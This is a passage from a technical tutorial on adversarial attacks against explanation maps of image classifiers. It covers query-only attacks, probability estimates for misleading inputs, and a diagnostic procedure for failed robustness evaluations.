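| VGG16, ImageNet | $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
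| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The last 40,000 queries reduced the error by only 25–34%, and many runs stopped improving after about 25,000.

The attack did worst on guided backpropagation with VGG16 and MobileNet. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the error was about ten times as large as for the other methods. But on Inception-v3, guided backpropagation was one of the two easiest methods to attack. Plain gradients had the smallest error throughout. MobileNet was harder to attack than VGG16 for every method, which Vitrack Tamam and colleagues attribute to VGG16's larger number of parameters. But the search changed MobileNet's outputs only a third as much as VGG16's, so it may have balanced the two parts of the loss differently.

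These errors don't translate into a success rate. If the scores of a 224×224 map add up to one, their mean is about 0.00002. Two unrelated maps whose scores have a standard deviation equal to this mean would differ by a mean squared error of about $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$, which is also the final error for VGG16. Real maps can be more concentrated and start much further apart, so the final error is only informative when compared with the starting error. The comparison of explanation methods has the same problem, because a method that concentrates its scores on few pixels has larger errors from the start. In the published example images, though, the maps after the attack closely resemble their targets. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance did not always make an attack more convincing, and they call for a better measure.

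AttaXAI also has no perturbation budget, and its loss does not penalise changes to the image. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the mean squared change of the image grew from 0.010 after 10,000 queries to 0.033 after 50,000. If colour values run from 0 to 1, 0.033 is a typical change of 46 on the 0-to-255 scale, which would be easy to see. If the values have been standardised, as pretrained ImageNet networks usually require, it is a change of about 10. A tester comparing this attack with a white-box one should clip the image to the same $\varepsilon$ after every step.

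### An attack in a single step

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, do without the repeated search. Their untargeted attack blends a few colour values from another image into the original:

1. Query the model for the class probabilities of the original image and note the runner-up class, the one with the second-highest probability.
2. From a collection of images of that class, pick the one that the model assigns to it with the highest confidence.
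3. Compute the explanation map of this second image and select a share $k$ of its positive scores, starting from the highest.
4. At the selected positions, replace each colour value $x_i$ of the original with $(1 - a)\,x_i + a\,\bar{x}_i$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the value in the second image and $a$ is a small weight.

The attacker needs predictions, one explanation map and a suitable collection of images. The construction does not use the original image's map, which the tester needs only to measure the effect. With a weight of $a = 0.03$, no colour value can change by more than 3% of its range, or 7.65 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is just within a budget of $\varepsilon = 8$. The largest weight that Pesce and colleagues tried, 0.15, allows changes of up to 38.

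They tested ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a transformer, on ImageNet images. For each original, they tried three images from the runner-up class. The baseline was Gaussian noise. They report the sum of the absolute changes in the map's scores as a percentage of the original map's total. DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference inputs. The following results are for $a = 0.03$ and $k = 20\%$.

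| Explanation method | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 56% | 46% | 58% | 30% |
| Integrated gradients | 52% | 46% | 49% | 18% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 49% | 42% | 89% | 41% |

On ResNet-18, the attack changed the maps only slightly more than noise did. With $k = 1\%$, it did worse than noise for integrated gradients (14% against 17.5%) and for DeepLIFT SHAP (11.5% against 15%), and larger weights did not reverse this. On ViT-B16, it clearly beat noise for all three methods.

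At the settings in the table, the confidence in the predicted class changed by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points under attack and by 0.3 to 0.6 under noise. With $a = 0.15$ and $k = 80\%$, the average change for DeepLIFT SHAP was 17 points on ResNet-18 and 13 on ViT-B16. The average change in confidence does not measure how many images changed predicted class.

The attack looks weaker when it is matched with noise that changes the confidence by a similar amount. For DeepLIFT SHAP on ResNet-18, the attack at $a = 0.03$ changed the map by 49% and the confidence by 1.45 points, while noise at the next strength, $a = 0.06$, changed the map by 58% and the confidence by 1.3 points. Pesce and colleagues claim that their attack gets a similar effect from a smaller $a$ and is therefore harder to notice. At equal $a$, however, the attacked images resembled the originals slightly less than the noisy ones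 did.

Their measure also rises when all scores grow by the same factor. Without the individual maps, nobody can tell how much of the 89% on ViT-B16 comes from scores moving to other pixels.

Choosing the runner-up class seems to help. On CIFAR-10, injecting values from that class changed the maps at least as much as injecting values from other classes. But a one-step attack doesn't try again after a failure, so when it fails on an image, the tester has tried only a few of the points within the budget.

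### Looking for the worst case with a genetic algorithm

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022; published at a conference in 2023) uses queries alone to estimate both how different the map can get within the budget while the label stays the same, and how likely a random input within the budget is to have a badly changed map.

They compare maps by Pearson correlation and count two maps as inconsistent below 0.4, consistent above 0.6, and neither in between. Here, a nearby input is misleading if it keeps the label but its map has a correlation below 0.4 with the original map.

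For the worst case, they use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 1,000 perturbed images. Every image gets a fitness

$$F(x') = \begin{cases} \;\;\,1/r(x') & \text{if the label is unchanged,} \\ -1/r(x') & \text{if it has changed,} \end{cases}$$

where $r(x')$ is the correlation between its map and the original one. An image with a correlation of 0.5 has a fitness of 2, one with 0.1 has a fitness of 10, and an image that reaches 0.1 by losing its label has −10. In each round, the algorithm

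- selects parents at random, with a probability proportional to their fitness,
- exchanges half of the features between two parents at random to produce two children,
- changes some features of the children at random, without leaving the budget,
- and forms the next population from parents and children.

The search runs for 500 rounds and uses 500,000 evaluations per image, ten times as many as AttaXAI. In the published examples, the correlation stopped falling after about 300 rounds, and increasing the population beyond 500 brought little improvement.

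The fitness is the reciprocal of the correlation, so the search drives the correlation toward zero. A map with a correlation of −0.5 would be less like the original than one with 0.02, but its fitness would be lower. This doesn't affect whether an attack meets the 0.4 threshold, but it keeps the correlations in the reported worst cases from falling much below zero.

Random sampling is a far weaker attack than a genetic algorithm with the same number of evaluations. Huang and colleagues ran both on 100 images per dataset and recorded the largest mean squared error between the maps. The genetic algorithm's error was about 6 times as large as random sampling's on MNIST, 72 times on CIFAR-10 and roughly 250 times on CelebA, a set of face photographs. A tester who finds nothing after half a million random perturbations has therefore learned little about what a guided search could find.

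### Estimating the probability of a misleading input

The second question is what share of nearby inputs are misleading. If a tester draws inputs uniformly from everything within the budget, this share is the probability $P$ that a drawn input is misleading. In the max example, with a budget of 0.006 around (1.00, 0.99), a worst-case search can always swap the map, but only 1.4% of the reachable inputs lie beyond the kink.

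When $P$ is 1%, a few thousand random draws are enough to measure it. When it is one in a billion, a tester would need billions of draws to see a few hits. Subset simulation, a method from reliability engineering, gets around this by splitting the rare event into a chain of more common ones:

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1) \, P(F_2 \mid F_1) \, P(F_3 \mid F_2) \cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

Here $F_1$ contains all the inputs within the budget, $F_m$ contains only the misleading ones, and every event in between demands a slightly more different map than the one before. The procedure is:

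1. Draw a set of random inputs within the budget and compute their maps.
2. Find the correlation that only a share $\rho$ of them, say 10%, fall below, and keep those inputs.
3. Refill the set by starting random walks from the inputs kept. A step counts only if it stays within the budget and below the current correlation. Huang and colleagues let each walk run for 250 steps.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ever lower correlations until the threshold of 0.4 is reached.

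If $\rho$ is 10%, an estimate of $10^{-8}$ takes about eight such stages. The number of samples required for subset simulation grows roughly with the square of $\ln P$, whereas simple random sampling requires a number proportional to $1/P$. On MNIST, subset simulation took less than two minutes per estimate, while simple random sampling with $10^8$ draws took about 22 minutes. On CIFAR-10, simple random sampling took 154 minutes.

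The estimates agreed well with simple sampling where both methods work. But with $10^8$ draws, an event with $\ln P = -18$ produces only one or two hits, so simple sampling can't check estimates for much rarer events. Those estimates depend on the random walks having reached all the relevant regions, and they are too low if the walks missed one.

Huang and colleagues stop the estimator at $\ln P = -100$, where $P$ is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. A reported value of −100 therefore means that $P$ is at or below this floor, but not necessarily zero.

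### Results for three datasets

The table below gives the average worst-case correlation over 100 images, followed by the probability $P$ that a random nearby input is misleading. The original lists the average of $\ln P$, so the probabilities here are $e$ raised to that average. For the ordinary MNIST model, $e^{-3.87}$ is about 0.02, and for the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, $e^{-18.63}$ is about 8 in a billion. "Floor" means $\ln P = -100$.

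| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06; $2 \times 10^{-2}$ | 0.02; $8 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.08; $4 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Penalty on the gradient | 0.10; $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.01; $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.06; $3 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| Penalty on the Hessian | 0.17; $6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.08; $8 \times 10^{-44}$ | 0.09; floor |
| Both penalties | 0.20; $5 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.06; $2 \times 10^{-43}$ | 0.06; floor |
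| Adversarial training | 0.21; $4 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.25; floor | 0.55; floor |

Adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed images that raise its error, gave the highest worst-case correlation on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it also cut test accuracy from 88% to 70%.

Huang and colleagues do not report success rates, but the average worst-case correlation gives a lower limit on them. If no correlation is negative, an average of 0.02 means that the search got below 0.4 on at least 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. The chance of hitting a misleading input at random on CIFAR-10 is 8 in a billion, according to the table. For the ordinary models on MNIST and CelebA, the lower limits on the success rate are 85% and 80%.

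The difference between MNIST and the other datasets may come partly from MNIST's larger budget, which lets noise change the map more. On a 0-to-1 scale, the budget was 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CelebA. For MNIST, the paper gives 0.3 in the text and 0.1 in a table, both larger than the other two budgets.

Huang and colleagues also studied inputs that change the label but keep the map similar to the original, with a correlation above 0.6. Such an input could make a wrong prediction look well founded. The genetic algorithm found them easily, with average correlations of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.86 for the ordinary models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They were extremely rare among random inputs, at about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ for MNIST and around $10^{-31}$ for the other two, because the noise has to change the prediction first.

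### Results by explanation method

On 100 MNIST images, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients resisted misleading inputs best, and guided backpropagation and gradient times input resisted them least, both in the worst case and in probability. A second comparison covers four networks on CIFAR-10, and each cell again contains the average worst-case correlation and the converted probability.

| Network | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT |
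|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.017; $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.038; $2.7 \times 10^{-20}$ | 0.004; $2.5 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.021; $6.1 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.055; $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.117; $6.4 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.052; $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.071; $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| VGG16 | 0.077; $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.123; $5.9 \times 10^{-24}$ | 0.113; $2.3 \times 10^{-21}$ | 0.021; $6.1 \times 10^{-20}$ |
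| DLA | 0.074; $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.095; $3.5 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.008; $1.3 \times 10^{-2}$ | 0.093; $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$ |

Integrated gradients did best on both measures on every network, probably because they average the gradient over a path, so a single kink matters less. Even so, on every network the search reduced their average correlation to 0.12 or less, and at least about 70% of the attacks succeeded.

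The order of the other methods varies by network. Grad-CAM's probability ranges from $2 \times 10^{-21}$ on VGG16 to more than 1% on DLA. On ResNet20, the methods rank differently by probability than by worst-case correlation. Grad-CAM has the lowest worst-case correlation of the four, so it is the easiest to change deliberately, but random noise is millions of times less likely to change it than to change gradient times input.

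On ImageNet, with 20 images and a large residual network, misleading inputs were common for some methods. Their probability was about 1% for gradient times input, with a worst-case correlation of 0.16, and about $10^{-17}$ for integrated gradients, with a worst case of 0.19. For FullGrad, which combines gradients from all the layers, the probability estimate reached its floor, and the worst-case correlation was 0.32.

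Because the method needs only queries, Huang and colleagues could also test LIME and SHAP. On MNIST, about 70% of random nearby inputs changed these maps. Much of this fragility came from a preliminary step that divides the image into segments. When they held the segments fixed, the probability that a random nearby input changed the LIME map fell from 69% to about $10^{-15}$. Query-only tests of such methods are slow. One thousand maps of CIFAR-10 images took 0.09 seconds with gradient times input and nearly five minutes with LIME, so 500 rounds of the genetic algorithm would take about 45 seconds with gradient times input and 41 hours with LIME.

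### Why attacks succeed where random noise almost never does

The gap between the two numbers follows from the number of features. Suppose the map changes once the sum $w \cdot \delta$ passes a threshold, where $w$ has length 1 and spreads its weight evenly over $d$ features. As in the single-unit model above, an attack can bring this sum to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. Uniform noise pushes the features in unrelated directions that mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$. The attack can therefore reach $\sqrt{3d}$ standard deviations of the noise, which is 96 for a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$.

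If the map flips at one sixteenth of the distance the attack can reach, the attack succeeds easily. Random noise flips the map only if it lands six standard deviations from its average, which happens about once in a billion draws. An attack can therefore be very easy even when random noise almost never flips the map.

Much smaller probabilities are also unsurprising when inputs have many features. A CelebA image in these tests has 12,288, and a region that covers 99% of the range of every feature takes up less than $10^{-53}$ of the total volume. This could explain why the estimator hit its floor on the CelebA model with the Hessian penalty even though the average worst-case correlation was 0.09, which means the search must have succeeded on at least 77% of those images. Alternatively, the random walks may have missed some of the misleading regions. In both cases, a tester would be wrong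 to treat the floor as proof of robustness.

A change to the model can also improve one of the two measures and worsen the other. The gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 made misleading inputs about 23 times rarer, but the average worst-case correlation fell from 0.02 to 0.01.

### What an average of logarithms hides

Huang and colleagues average $\ln P$ over the images, so the converted probabilities are geometric means. Suppose one image has a probability of 10% and another of $10^{-15}$. Their geometric mean is $10^{-8}$, but a user who explains both images under random noise will see a changed map in 5% of cases. The expected number of changed maps depends on the arithmetic mean, which is never smaller than the geometric mean and can be much larger.

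This matters for CIFAR-10, where the paper gives several values for the same kind of probability:

| Setting | Average $\ln P$ | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of training schemes, 100 images | −18.63 | $8 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Comparison of networks, ResNet20, gradient times input | −20.32 | $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Comparison of networks, ResNet20, integrated gradients | −45.05 | $2.7 \times 10^{-20}$ |
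| Separate test on 10 images | −0.79 | 45% |

The top two values probably describe the same setting on different samples of images. Both are for a ResNet20, their worst-case correlations agree after rounding (0.02 and 0.017), and Huang and colleagues use gradient times input as the explanation method in their preliminary tests. The value for integrated gradients differs because it is for a different explanation method.

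The 45% is harder to reconcile. The paper does not name the explanation method used in that test, so a more fragile method could be responsible. The choice of images could also explain it. If 82 of 100 images had a probability of 45% and the other 18 were at the floor, the average of $\ln P$ would be −18.65, almost exactly the published figure. A random sample of ten images would then include none of the 18 robust ones about one time in seven. With this split, random noise would change the map of a typical image nearly half the time, and no image would have a probability near 8 in a billion. The split is consistent with the published averages, so "8 in a billion" is weak evidence that accidents are rare on CIFAR-10.

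The 2% for MNIST also deserves some caution, because the value −3.87 appears both as the average over 100 images and in a preliminary test on a single image, and the two need not agree.

A tester can avoid these problems by reporting the estimate for every image, or at least the median, the arithmetic mean and the number of images at the floor.

### Deliberate manipulation and accidental noise

If someone might manipulate the inputs, the tester needs to know the worst case, because an attacker will search for misleading inputs however rare they are. A $10^{-9}$ probability that a randomly drawn input is misleading gives no protection against 500,000 well-chosen queries.

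The probability is the relevant number for noise from a camera or scanner, but only if it is estimated with noise that resembles real noise. Uniform noise changes each feature independently, whereas lower contrast or JPEG compression changes many pixels together. Repetto and colleagues tested medical images under both attacks and everyday damage, and found that the best explanation methods can differ between the two. One group of methods was clearly the most robust to attacks, but under everyday damage some methods kept the highlighted regions in place while others better preserved the scores of individual pixels.

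Most tests for accidental changes can use direct sampling instead of subset simulation. A hospital that would accept one changed map in a thousand can apply realistic noise to an image 3,000 times and compare the maps. If none of them counts as changed, the probability of a change for that image and that kind of noise is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Subset simulation becomes worthwhile when the acceptable rate is so low that direct sampling would take too long.

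## Finding out why an attack failed

When a search ends without a successful input, there are three possibilities:

- **Defective search:** a successful input exists within the budget, but the search missed it.
- **Missed criterion:** the map moved, but the result broke a constraint or fell short of the threshold.
- **No successful input:** nothing within the budget meets the criterion, so every search must fail.

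The max function at (1.00, 0.99) can produce all three kinds of failure. The input (0.99, 1.00), only 0.01 away, has the swapped map, but a search that uses the ReLU model's derivatives never leaves the starting point. Suppose the budget is 0.006 and the output may change by at most 0.001. A better search reaches (0.994, 0.996), where the map has swapped, but the output has fallen by 0.004. With a budget of 0.004, the map cannot change.

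When an attack misses its criterion, a better search might still have met it. In the example, no search could have, because the map swaps only where $x_2$ is the larger feature, and $x_2$ cannot rise above 0.996.

Researchers who attack labels have studied failed searches for longer than those who attack explanations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences, which are modifications to a model meant to make its label harder to change. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were useless for the search, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined 13 later defences with attacks adapted to each. According to Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, the original evaluations of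 all 13 had overestimated robustness.

### The loss does not move

If the log of a failed attack on a ReLU network shows the same loss at every step, a zero gradient and an unchanged input, the cause is usually that ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

A softplus copy helps only if its $\beta$ suits the distance to the kink. In the max example, the derivative of the first feature's score with respect to $x_1$ is $\beta\sigma(1-\sigma)$:

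| $\beta$ | First feature's score at (1.00, 0.99) | Derivative of that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5025 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.731 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 1 | $4 \times 10^{-40}$ |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |

With $\beta = 1{,}000$, signed steps still work, because they use only the direction of the derivative. Ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 would move the features by just 0.00005. With $\beta = 10{,}000$, even signed steps fail, because $\sigma$ rounds to exactly 1 and the computed derivative is zero. (PyTorch's softplus switches to a straight line by default once $\beta z$ exceeds 20, so it reaches zero even sooner.)

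No single $\beta$ is right for all units. At (3, 1), where the kink is much further away, $\beta = 100$ gives no usable derivative, while $\beta = 1$ gives a derivative of 0.10. This is a good reason to start with a small $\beta$ and raise it during the search, as Dombrowski and colleagues do.

Another remedy is a replacement whose slope fades more slowly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, attack the label and the map together, and they replace the ReLU's derivative with

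$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + z/\sqrt{z^2 + \tau} & (z < 0) \\ z/\sqrt{z^2 + \tau} & (z \ge 0) \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant such as $10^{-4}$. At $z = 1$, the slope of $h$ is about $10^{-4}$, while the corresponding slope for a softplus with $\beta = 100$ is about $10^{-42}$. The formula drops from 1 to 0 at $z = 0$, so the map it produces is wrong close to the kink, but its slope has the right sign on both sides.

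Zhang and colleagues report that $h$ worked much better than a sigmoid against plain gradients. Their sigmoid corresponds to a softplus with $\beta = 1$, so this doesn't show that $h$ works better than a softplus with a well-chosen $\beta$. *H-Sets* (2026), which uses second derivatives to find groups of interacting features, also uses $h$ instead of softplus because the results were less noisy.

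### The attack works on the copy but not on the original

Suppose a tester attacks the max function at (3, 1) with a budget of 0.9, running the search on a softplus copy with $\beta = 1$. The search lowers the first feature's score on the copy from 0.88 to 0.55, but the original model's map is (1, 0) at every input within the budget. Because the copy's loss falls smoothly, the tester has to log the original model's map as well to see that it never changed.

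Pintor and colleagues call it a transfer failure when an attack succeeds on a substitute model but not on the real one, and they flag every input where this happens. In one case, a defence compressed images before classifying them, but its developers had tested it with attacks made against the model without the compression. The defended model classified 74% of the attacked images correctly. When Pintor and colleagues adapted the attack to include an approximate derivative of the compression, accuracy fell to about 1%.

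Before attacking, a tester can compare the copy's map with the original's on unchanged images for several values of $\beta$. Dombrowski and colleagues did this and found that at small $\beta$, the gradient map began to resemble the maps of other methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps differ partly because a softplus unit with input 0 outputs $0.69/\beta$ instead of 0, and these differences can build up over many layers.

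Athalye and colleagues avoid this build-up by keeping the original model in the forward pass and using the smooth replacement only for the derivatives. For some defences, replacing the layer in both passes made their attack much less effective or useless. The evidence is less clear for explanations, where Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues succeeded with a full softplus copy, while Zhang and colleagues smoothed only the derivative. If the copy's explanation map differs visibly from the original's, keeping the ReLU in the forward pass is worth trying.

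### The label flips before the map changes

Suppose the max function has a rival class with a constant score of 0.997. With a budget of 0.008 and steps of 0.002, the search goes through these inputs:

| Step | Input | Output | Label kept | Map of the ReLU model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.998, 0.992) | 0.998 | yes | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.996, 0.994) | 0.996 | no | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0.994, 0.996) | 0.996 | no | (0, 1) |
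| 4 | (0.992, 0.998) | 0.998 | yes | (0, 1) |

A program that stops when the label first changes reports a failure at step 2, although step 4 succeeds. With a budget of 0.006, the search ends at step 3. No successful input exists within this budget, because $x_2$ cannot rise above the rival's 0.997, even though the log looks like a near miss.

If the label never changes back, the tester can take smaller steps or add a penalty for changes in the output. Another option is a version of Zhang and colleagues' attack that first updates the image to improve the desired prediction, then uses a binary search to find the largest step towards the desired map that keeps the model's confidence above a threshold.

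If the penalty is instead too heavy, the logged outputs stay nearly constant and the map hardly moves. For example, when the penalty holds the output of the max function at exactly 1.00, the attack needs a budget of 0.01 and fails with one of 0.008.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) identifies a related problem in attacks on labels, where one part of the loss dominates the search direction and makes a model look more robust than it is. Testers should therefore log the map term, the output term and the length of each term's gradient separately. Comparing the gradients is useful only after a few steps, because the output term and its gradient are both zero at the original input. If one gradient is thousands of times longer than the other, changing the weight between the terms by factors of ten is a reasonable next step.

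When the predicted class has a probability of almost 1, the scores before the softmax can change considerably with little effect on that probability, so a penalty on the probabilities stays small at first. Penalising the scores directly avoids this.

### The search stops too early

In the earlier search on the max function with $\beta = 100$, the second step brought a larger improvement than the first, so stopping after it would have been premature, and a third step swapped the map.

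Pintor and colleagues use the best loss so far to judge whether an attack has run for enough steps. If the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement, they treat the search as unfinished. On one defence whose developers had tested it with ten attack steps, the share of images classified correctly under attack fell from 48% to zero when the number of steps rose to 100. The rule needs an exception for a loss that never improves, because the total improvement is then zero and the percentage is undefined.

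*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. It says 100 to 1,000 steps are generally enough on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for attacks on labels with $\varepsilon = 8$ and a step size of 1, both on the 0-to-255 scale. Attacks on maps may need more, because many follow the derivatives of a copy of the model.

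An attack can also fail because its code discards a successful input. Pintor and colleagues found that the standard attack in four widely used libraries returned the last input it tried, even if an earlier one had succeeded. A tester who adapts such code for explanations has to correct this.

### Random noise hides the effect

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes between SmoothGrad's expected and empirical maps. The expected map is the average over all possible noise, while the empirical map is the average over a limited number of noisy copies of the input. An attack can change the expected map by less than the empirical map varies from run to run.

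In the max example with noise of standard deviation 0.1, moving the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.994, 0.996) lowers the first feature's expected score from 0.528 to 0.494. With 50 copies, the score has a standard deviation of 0.07 from run to run, so a tester who compares one map from before the attack with one from after it can barely detect this change. If each map has its own noise samples, the tester would need about 4,000 copies per map to make the change three times its random error. Using the same 50 noise samples for both maps reduces the error of the difference from 0.10 to 0.026.

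When an explanation method uses random noise, the logged loss can jump up and down, and repeating the final evaluation gives a different result. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness first. If the attack still fails, something else is wrong. If it succeeds, the tester can restore the randomness and average the search direction over fresh noise at every step, as Athalye and colleagues do for randomised models. The final map also needs fresh noise, since the attack can fit the input to one particular set of noise samples.

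*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found two problems in a defence meant to protect a model's predicted labels. A plot of the loss around one image was full of spikes. Holding the random preprocessing constant made the plot much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained.

### No input can produce the target map

The ReLU version of the max function has only two maps, (1, 0) and (0, 1). An attack with the target map (0.5, 0.5) succeeds on the softplus copy wherever $x_1 = x_2$, but on the original model it can't get closer than 0.71 to the target. In the log, the loss falls and then levels off at the same value after every restart.

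Some targets conflict with the explanation method itself:

- If the attack holds the output constant, the signed scores of integrated gradients have a fixed total, so a target with a different total is unreachable. (Rescaling the maps can remove this conflict.)
- With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiply each score by the pixel's value. A black pixel can rise to at most 0.031 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so it needs an average derivative 32 times as large as a white pixel's to get the same score.

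The shape of the target matters too. Zhang and colleagues tried to produce maps showing one solid rectangle or circle in a random place. For class activation mapping, which produces coarse, smooth maps, the resulting maps differed from the target by an average of 0.04 per pixel and from the original map by 0.50. For plain gradients, the differences were 0.10 and 0.16, so the attack had changed the maps but left them only somewhat closer to the target than to the original.

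A tester can try a less demanding target, such as a higher total score in one region, or run an untargeted attack. If the target is the explanation of another image with the same predicted label, at least one input with that label produces it, though that input may be far outside the perturbation budget.

### The map changes but the result does not count

An attack without a fixed budget can reach the desired map by changing the input enough for people to see. The log should therefore include the largest change to any feature as well as the average, because the average can be small even when a few pixels change a lot.

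Clipping after every step lets the search adapt to the limit, whereas clipping only at the end can undo the result. If an attack succeeded with a visible change, the tester can move the image back towards the original in small steps and keep the last version that still meets the criterion. For unbounded attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how large a change the attack needed to succeed.

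An attack can also stay within the budget but fall just short of the threshold. The tester should count it as a failure and record it as a near miss.

### A diagnostic procedure

Pintor and colleagues check the gradients on ten inputs before attacking all of them, because the full run is pointless if the gradients are useless. Checking the model's accuracy first is just as quick, and it matters because, as Mehrpanah and colleagues point out, a model's explanations can look most robust after its accuracy has fallen to chance. The checks below are ordered from quickest to slowest.

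1. **Check that the loss falls.** Plot it for the copy and for the original model. A flat line on both points to missing derivatives, and a fall on the copy alone points to a bad copy. If the loss is still falling at the end, double the number of steps.
2. **Compare with random noise.** Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random draws per input. If any draw meets the criterion on an input where the attack failed, the search was defective. If no draw does, little follows, because successful inputs can be extremely rare.
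3. **Enlarge the budget until success is expected.** Look for another image with the same predicted label whose map meets the criterion. Once the budget covers the largest difference between the two images in any feature, a successful input certainly exists. A search that still fails is defective.
4. **Restart.** Begin from about ten random points within the budget and keep the best result for each input. If all restarts end at similar losses, more of them are unlikely to help.
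5. **Change the objective.** Replace the top-k objective with the centre of mass, change the weight of the output term, or aim at the map of another image. Carlini and colleagues note that targeted attacks on labels sometimes succeed where an untargeted one fails, even though the untargeted task is easier in theory.
6. **Try a query-only method on the original model.** It needs no copy, so it avoids every problem with softplus. Starting it from the best input found so far saves queries. If it succeeds where the white-box attack failed, the white-box search was defective.

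After each repair, the tester should repeat the attack on every input where it had failed. The success rate should count an input as changed if any valid attack changed it.

An attack that passes all six checks may still have missed a successful input, and only a certificate can show that none exists. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise treating five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test, because some models with useless gradients don't show them. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs may not cover every case.

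### Which checks carry over from attacks on labels

Most of the warning signs compare two attacks, one of which should be at least as strong as the other. These comparisons also work for attacks on explanations if both attacks use the same success criterion. Checks need changes if they depend on how a label or its gradient normally behaves.

| Check for attacks on labels | Use for attacks on explanations |
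|---|---|
| Random noise should not succeed where a white-box attack fails | Carries over |
| A query-only attack should not beat a white-box attack | Carries over, but is more likely to expose a problem because the white-box attack often runs on a copy |
| One step should not beat many steps | Carries over if both attacks use the same objective and copy |
| A larger budget should never lower the success rate | Carries over |
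| A zero gradient is a sign of a problem in the model | Changes meaning, because a plain gradient map has zero derivatives in every ordinary ReLU network |
| The loss should not vary sharply near the input | Misses flat maps: Pintor and colleagues sample within a distance of 0.001, but the kink in the max example is 0.007 away |
| An attack without a budget should always succeed | Does not carry over in general |

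The last check works for labels because the search can turn the image into one from another class. An explanation attack has to keep the label, and there may be no input with that label and a sufficiently different map. For example, an attack on the gradient map of a linear model fails at any budget. This is why step 3 of the procedure requires a known image with the right label and map.

Carlini and colleagues also note that at a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. This argument doesn't apply to attacks on explanations either, because the grey image may have a different label from the original.

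### Planting a solution

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test the attack itself. They keep all layers of a classifier except the last and train a new last layer to separate points well inside the perturbation budget from a point on its edge. The point on the edge then has a different label from the original image, so a successful input is guaranteed to exist. If the attack does not find one, its failure on the original classifier is not evidence of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

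This test plants a change of label, so it needs a different construction for explanations. The max function is the simplest version. From (1.00, 0.99), correct code must swap the map with a budget of 0.006 and must fail with 0.004. For a real network, the tester can add one ReLU unit to the score of the predicted class:

$$S'_c(x') = S_c(x') + a \max\big(0,\; m(x') - t\big).$$

Here $m(x')$ is the average amount by which $x'$ exceeds the original image $x$ over the features of a chosen region, and $t$ is slightly smaller than $\varepsilon$. The unit is inactive at $x$ and switches on if every feature in the region rises by the full $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, $t = 0.029$ and $a = 100$, the unit then raises the score by only 0.1 but adds derivatives totalling 100 to the region. If the original derivatives add up to much less than 100, most of the attribution in the map shifts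 to that region. The tester has to confirm that this planted input stays in the valid colour range, keeps the label and meets the criterion.

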